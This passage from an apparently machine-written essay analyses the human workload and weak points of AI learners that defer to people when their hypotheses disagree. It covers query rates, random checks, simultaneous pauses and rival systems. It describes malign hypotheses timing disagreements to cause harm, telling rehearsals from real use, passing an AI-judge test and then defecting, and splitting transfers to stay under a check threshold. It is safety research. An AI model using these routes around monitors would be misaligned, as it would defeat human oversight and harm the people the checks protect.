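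| Kosoy's delegating agent | An advisor | Some hypothesis gives the advisor no chance of taking the action | About ln N / (ηε) | The advisor never acts unsafely; the world has finitely many states | Force queries; choose among safe actions for a while |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimist | A mentor | The mentor's plan looks better than the agent's worst case by a random margin | None, but the query probability tends to zero | The true world-model and mentor-model are in their classes | Steer the agent by predicting ruin for other plans |
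| Plaut and colleagues' agent | A mentor | The input is far from known examples, or a random check falls due | Grows as t<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup> for n-dimensional inputs | The mentor's policy is learnable; similar inputs need similar actions | Choose the action on familiar inputs until a check catches it |
| Consensus sampling | Nobody in particular | The algorithm rejects R replies in a row | None | At least s of the k models are safe | Make the system abstain more often |

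None of these limits takes account of how long an answer takes, or of what happens in the meantime.

### From a query rate to a working day

In the travel agency simulation, the imitator made about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, or 1.5%. Christiano's open problem concerned a system that handles 100,000 questions a day. At the simulation's rate, people would have to answer about 1,500 of them a day. If each answer takes a minute, that is 25 hours, slightly more than three people can work in eight-hour shifts. If each takes ten minutes, the service would need more than 30 people.

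Many trusted sources have much less time. *The absentee billionaire* describes a man called Hugh who is awake for only ten minutes a day. If he spent all ten minutes on queries, at 30 seconds each, he could answer 20 a day. A system that handled 100,000 questions a day for him could ask him about 0.02% of them, 75 times less often than the imitator did.

The 1.5% figure doesn't transfer to other tasks, and even for the same simulation it can be scaled up in more than one way. As a share of real requests, the rate was about 4%, which would mean 4,000 answers a day. But the learner asked mainly to settle 12 unknown probabilities, and had little reason to ask again once it had settled them. By that reasoning, a service with the same three clients would need about 490 answers in total, however many requests arrived, nearly all of them on the first day.

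Most services also keep having to deal with new people and situations. In the simulation, the learner needed very roughly 140 answers to learn one client's tastes. If the agency took on ten new clients a day and learned each one's tastes from scratch, it would need about 1,400 answers every day for as long as it kept growing. The simulation also had only half a million hypotheses, none of them malign.

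Even when the rate falls, the work can fall slowly. This would happen if the first day took 1,500 answers and the total then grew as t<sup>2/3</sup>, the fastest long-run growth that the imitator's proof allows.

| Day | Answers that day | Share of questions | Hours of work at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1.5% | 25 |
| 2 | 880 | 0.88% | 15 |
| 30 | 320 | 0.32% | 5 |
| 365 | 140 | 0.14% | 2 |

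Over the year, people would answer about 77,000 of the 36.5 million questions. After a year, one person could answer each day's deferred questions in a morning, but the service would have needed three people on the first day. A KWIK learner would eventually stop asking.

### Random checks need fewer people but miss more

Christiano once proposed an arrangement that takes much less human time. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that does what it predicts a person would say, and consults the person about each decision with only a tiny probability, such as 0.001%. At 100,000 decisions a day, that is about one answer a day. The reply can come long after the decision because the system doesn't wait for it. The person can spend hours on a choice that the machine made in seconds, and can oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day.

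Random checks usually miss a rare mistake, as Christiano explains in Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*. If the learner gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, it makes 99 bad decisions, on average, before one that gets corrected. A guarantee of at most ten mistakes then allows about 1,000 bad decisions. With feedback on only 0.001% of decisions, a single mistake in the guarantee allows about 100,000 bad decisions, which is as many decisions as the system makes in a full day.

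Randomly checking 1% of questions requires the person to answer 1,000 a day, not many fewer than the 1,500 at the imitator's rate, and still lets a fatal answer through 99 times in 100. Christiano concluded that designers need a way to direct the learner's attention to the cases most likely to surprise it. Disagreement among hypotheses does this, and the person replies before the learner acts. But the customer has to wait for that reply, a delay that Christiano's arrangement avoids.

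### When many systems ask at once

If 1,500 queries arrive evenly over 24 hours, about one arrives each minute, and two people who take a minute per query can keep up. But if 1,000 pharmacies run copies of the same learner and a manufacturer recalls a common drug, the news may make the hypotheses disagree in every copy, because the copies started with the same hypotheses and have seen similar data. If 1,000 queries then reach the same two people at once, the last customer waits more than eight hours.

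In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano listed several big open problems for the approach, including the possibility that many systems would pause to ask at the same time. Systems that never ask would keep acting during the pause, so the least careful systems could end up in control.

A malign hypothesis could also cause such a pause deliberately. If it is in every copy's plausible set, it can disagree about every question on a chosen day. Sharing replies helps a great deal here, because once the first reply refutes the hypothesis, every copy can drop it and reconsider its own question, and most of the queue may disappear. Sharing helps less when the disagreement comes from ordinary uncertainty, since each pharmacy may have a patient on a different combination of drugs.

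Kosoy thought designers could delegate the problem by starting with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of trying to control trillions of robots through human oversight. She expected its solution to be better than anything people could devise. A research project can probably wait a day for an answer, so a pause would matter much less. But her plan needs everyone else to hold off on the trillions of robots until the project is finished.

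### Asking before the question arrives

Taylor saw the same difficulty with a single system, whose predictors might disagree at a time when nobody wants it to stop. Her partial remedy in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* is to predict which questions will come up, find one on which the predictors disagree, and ask it early. For example, a pharmacy's system could check the next day's repeat prescriptions in the evening and ask the pharmacist about the ones its predictors disagree on before the shop opens.

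She limited how hard the system may search. It shouldn't look at the predictors' internals or search through a huge number of possibilities. Without these limits, the system could again find a malign predictor's manipulative page and show it to the person.

Taylor's reason is that a weak search can pass only a little information from the predictors to the person. Choosing one question out of 1,000 conveys at most about 10 bits, and choosing one out of a billion about 30. A manipulative message of 300 characters contains about 300 bits, even at the low rate of one bit per character that theorists often use for English. A malign predictor that can only pick from tomorrow's 1,000 prescriptions can't write such a message, although it can still pick the most awkward prescription.

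According to Taylor, KWIK-style algorithms generally still work with look-ahead, and some of the experiments that Cohen and colleagues reviewed used a form of it. In work by Brown and others, the imitator can ask at any time how the demonstrator would act in any of a finite number of situations, and it concentrates on those where it estimates the most value is at risk. The review reports that these imitators needed few answers and had limited losses. A fixed, finite list of situations fits within Taylor's limits if it is short.

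Asking ahead works only as well as the system can forecast which questions will arise. Emergencies are hard to forecast, and they are also where a pause does the most harm. A malign hypothesis that bases its predictions on the whole history may also be able to distinguish a rehearsal from the real event. It could match the other hypotheses' predictions in the evening and differ the next morning, when a customer is waiting. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano addressed a related problem. He argued that checks are a reliable guide to real use if the system decides at random, and only after the learner has acted, which cases a person will label, because the learner then can't behave better on the checked cases. Asking in advance lacks this protection, so the system still needs the consensus rule when the real question arrives.

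Grouping queries can also make them less disruptive. Hoque and colleagues noticed that people often find it easier to answer several questions in a row than the same number spread over a long time. Their robot starts asking when its estimated error exceeds one threshold and continues until the estimate falls below a lower one. Cohen and colleagues report that this requires more answers in total but causes fewer interruptions.

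### Whether asking can be less safe than acting

Kosoy's threshold rule assumes that replacing a safe prediction with a query can't make the behaviour unsafe. This is reasonable when the situation doesn't change while the learner waits. For example, shipping an online order a day late or taking an extra hour to issue a refund does little harm.

The assumption can fail even without an emergency if the learner pauses partway through a series of actions. Suppose a dispensing machine gives a patient two medicines, the second of which prevents a dangerous side effect of the first. Giving both or neither is safe, but giving only the first is not. If the hypotheses disagree about the second medicine after the machine has given the first, stopping to ask leaves the patient with only the first. The machine could avoid this by checking for agreement on the whole series before it starts, but only if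 it can foresee every step.

Malign hypotheses make the problem worse because they can disagree just when a pause would do harm. Suppose a pause is harmful on one question in 1,000, and malign hypotheses can force 1,043 queries, the limit in the earlier example of the threshold rule. About one of those queries would do harm if they fell at random, but all 1,043 could if the hypotheses disagreed only on the harmful questions. Like a limit on errors, a limit on queries restricts how many occur but not when.

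Designers can reduce the harm from deferring by giving the learner something safe to do while it waits. A car can slow down and pull over, and a pharmacy can offer the patient a day's supply of the old medicine. In an emergency, the system carries out this fallback without the consensus rule checking it. If every fallback is dangerous, someone has to decide whether a likely answer now is better than a correct one later. The threshold rule and the KWIK protocol can't make that comparison, because neither assigns a penalty to delay.

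### Slow, tired and mistaken people

The guarantees treat the trusted source as correct by definition. For an imitator, the true hypothesis is whichever one predicts what the demonstrator does, including the demonstrator's mistakes. If a pharmacist answers 1% of 1,500 daily queries wrongly, the learner passes 15 wrong answers on to customers each day and learns to make the same mistakes.

Reward-seeking agents need an even better advisor, since they may seek out the advisor's rare errors. In the discussion under Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's announcement, Kosoy said that the proof for her delegating agent extends easily to an advisor who sometimes acts unsafely, with a probability far below that of optimal actions. She also gave a rough bound for a related agent that has to infer what its user wants. If the advisor's chance of an unsafe action at each step is at most about e<sup>−β</sup>, the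 agent's chance of an unsafe action over H steps is at most about H<sup>2/3</sup>/β. For 1,000 steps, keeping the agent's chance below 1% takes a β of 10,000. The bound then requires an advisor who errs less than once in 10<sup>4,342</sup> decisions, which no person could manage. The bound may be this weak because of the proof rather than the agent.

Consulting more people reduces independent mistakes. Christiano noted that any group could fill the role, even a whole democracy. If three pharmacists each independently get 1% of questions wrong, the majority is wrong on about 0.03%. Wrong answers fall from 15 a day to one every two days, but the service then needs 4,500 answers a day. The pharmacists may also have learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

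People are also likely to answer less carefully when they get too many questions. If one of the 1,500 daily queries is dangerous to approve, someone who approves everything without reading will be right 99.93% of the time, so a high rate of correct answers is no evidence that anyone is paying attention. Managers could mix in test questions with known answers. To be 95% confident that a person misses fewer than 1% of dangerous requests, they would need about 300 such tests without a miss. Checking this every day would add a fifth to the workload.

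Asking too few questions causes the opposite problem. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano gives two reasons not to reduce human involvement to zero. The system needs some training data, and a person who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. He considered the need for practice a very weak requirement, because one operator can get enough by overseeing a warehouse of thousands of machines. He offers no data for this. The requirement may be harder to meet under the consensus rule, which sends the operator unusual, disputed questions instead of the ordinary decisions that random checks would include. After a year without any disputes, the next question may be both critical and unfamiliar.

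The user study of ThriftyDAgger was a short experiment, so it can't show how carefully somebody would answer the thousandth request in a week.

### Questions that nobody can judge

Some questions are too hard for any human, however alert. Christiano's example is whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. He had proposed training a system on such questions by splitting them. The trainer also asks about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if all three answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half and splits it the same way, continuing until the question is whether one particular number is prime, which a person can check.

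Suppose the learner wrongly believes that 1 is prime and answers every other question consistently with that belief. The final answer is then wrong, but the trainer's random path reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts. Even if the learner were evenly split about whether 1 is prime, it would make about 8,000 errors before it found out, whereas Christiano thought one error should have been enough.

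A consensus learner that holds both opinions could do much better. It would compare its hypotheses on all 8,000 single numbers, find that they disagree about only one, and ask the person about that one. This works as long as the system can check every small question, and the whole tree has only about 16,000 questions. With 100-bit numbers, as in his other example, there are far too many to check, and the system would have to guess where its hypotheses disagree.

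Splitting also requires that the person's answers to the small questions determine the answer to the large one, as they do in arithmetic. They may not determine whether a new drug will be safe over 20 years, and if they don't, an imitator will reproduce whatever the person believes.

### A rival that never asks

Even a perfect trusted source would slow the system down. Suppose a job has 100 steps that each take a computer one second, and a person takes ten minutes to reply to a query. A rival system that never asks finishes in 100 seconds.

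| Query rate | Average wait | Average total time | Compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 900 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 10 times as long |
| 0.14% | 84 seconds | 184 seconds | 1.8 times |
| 0.02% | 12 seconds | 112 seconds | 1.1 times |

At a 1.5% deferral rate, about 78% of jobs include at least one pause, and a customer who wants results immediately will probably go elsewhere. These figures exclude the extra computation for running several hypotheses, which makes each step slower or more expensive.

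In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assesses each proposal on two kinds of alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness concerns how expensive the system is to produce, and performance competitiveness concerns how useful it is once built. A learner that never stops asking is at a disadvantage on both, because its early queries make training more expensive and its later ones make the product slower. An imitator has a further disadvantage in performance because it can't do much better than the person it copies.

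Christiano has long argued that a safe method has to keep up with unsafe ones. In *Handling adversarial errors*, he considered replacing supervised learning, which trains systems on labelled examples, with something easier to control. He rejected the idea because supervised learning works so well in practice that giving it up would be "a massive handicap". His wish for a learner that notices whatever an attacker inside its hypotheses would notice follows the same principle, and he thought a learner that can't keep up has other problems anyway.

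Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. If that is right, the world should accept a good deal of delay to reduce the risk. But a company that deploys a slower system bears the whole cost of the delay and gets only a small part of the benefit.

One reply is that the disadvantage shrinks as queries become rarer, as the table shows. That may be enough for a stable task. The reply is weaker for a system whose work keeps changing, and weaker still in the careful system's first month, when a rival that never asks can win customers. Christiano's point about shared training data helps here, since many similar systems can learn from one set of answers. If 1,000 pharmacies share every answer, each may need to ask only a few questions.

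A second reply is to have AI systems answer the queries. If an AI settled 95% of the 1,500 daily queries in a second or so each, people would have to answer only 75. Christiano suggested a test for whether to rely on an AI's judgement. Designers would record the context of a decision, let people think it over at length, and see whether an AI or a person answering on the spot better predicted their conclusion. He argued that where the AI does better, the objection to automated decisions is much weaker, especially for decisions that people would have to make quickly or under emotional pressure.

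The test can reveal ordinary mistakes, but a malign AI would pass it and wait. The AI that answers queries is then the trusted source, so the guarantee holds only if it is honest. If it came from the same training process as the hypotheses, it may also share their blind spots. Iterated distillation and amplification avoids some of this by starting from a person and building up in rounds. Kosoy thought the rounds amount to imitation over a longer time, so designers would only need to make the learner more cautious, which would add a bounded burden. If the t<sup>2/3</sup> limit applies, ten rounds take about 4.6 times as many answers as one. Another commenter doubted the starting point, since people themselves probably have "bad safety properties".

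The third reply is to ask only when the stakes are high. If 1% of the 100,000 daily questions are high-stakes and the hypotheses disagree on 4% of those, people answer only 40 questions a day, and the other 99,000 questions run at full speed. Christiano's argument about a limited number of queries shows what this can achieve. Malign hypotheses will cause harm at the most damaging steps where the learner doesn't ask, so asking less often is worthwhile if those steps can't do much damage.

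Critical questions can be hard to spot in advance, but some kinds of action are easy to recognise. A bank can require the hypotheses to agree on every transfer above 10,000 dollars, and a pharmacy can do the same for every prescription drug. On the remaining steps, the system follows its most likely hypothesis without comparing it with the others, so if that hypothesis is malign, it controls those steps. It could then move 9 million dollars in 1,000 transfers of 9,000 dollars each. The bank can add a limit on the daily total, but it has to anticipate this and every other way around the rule.
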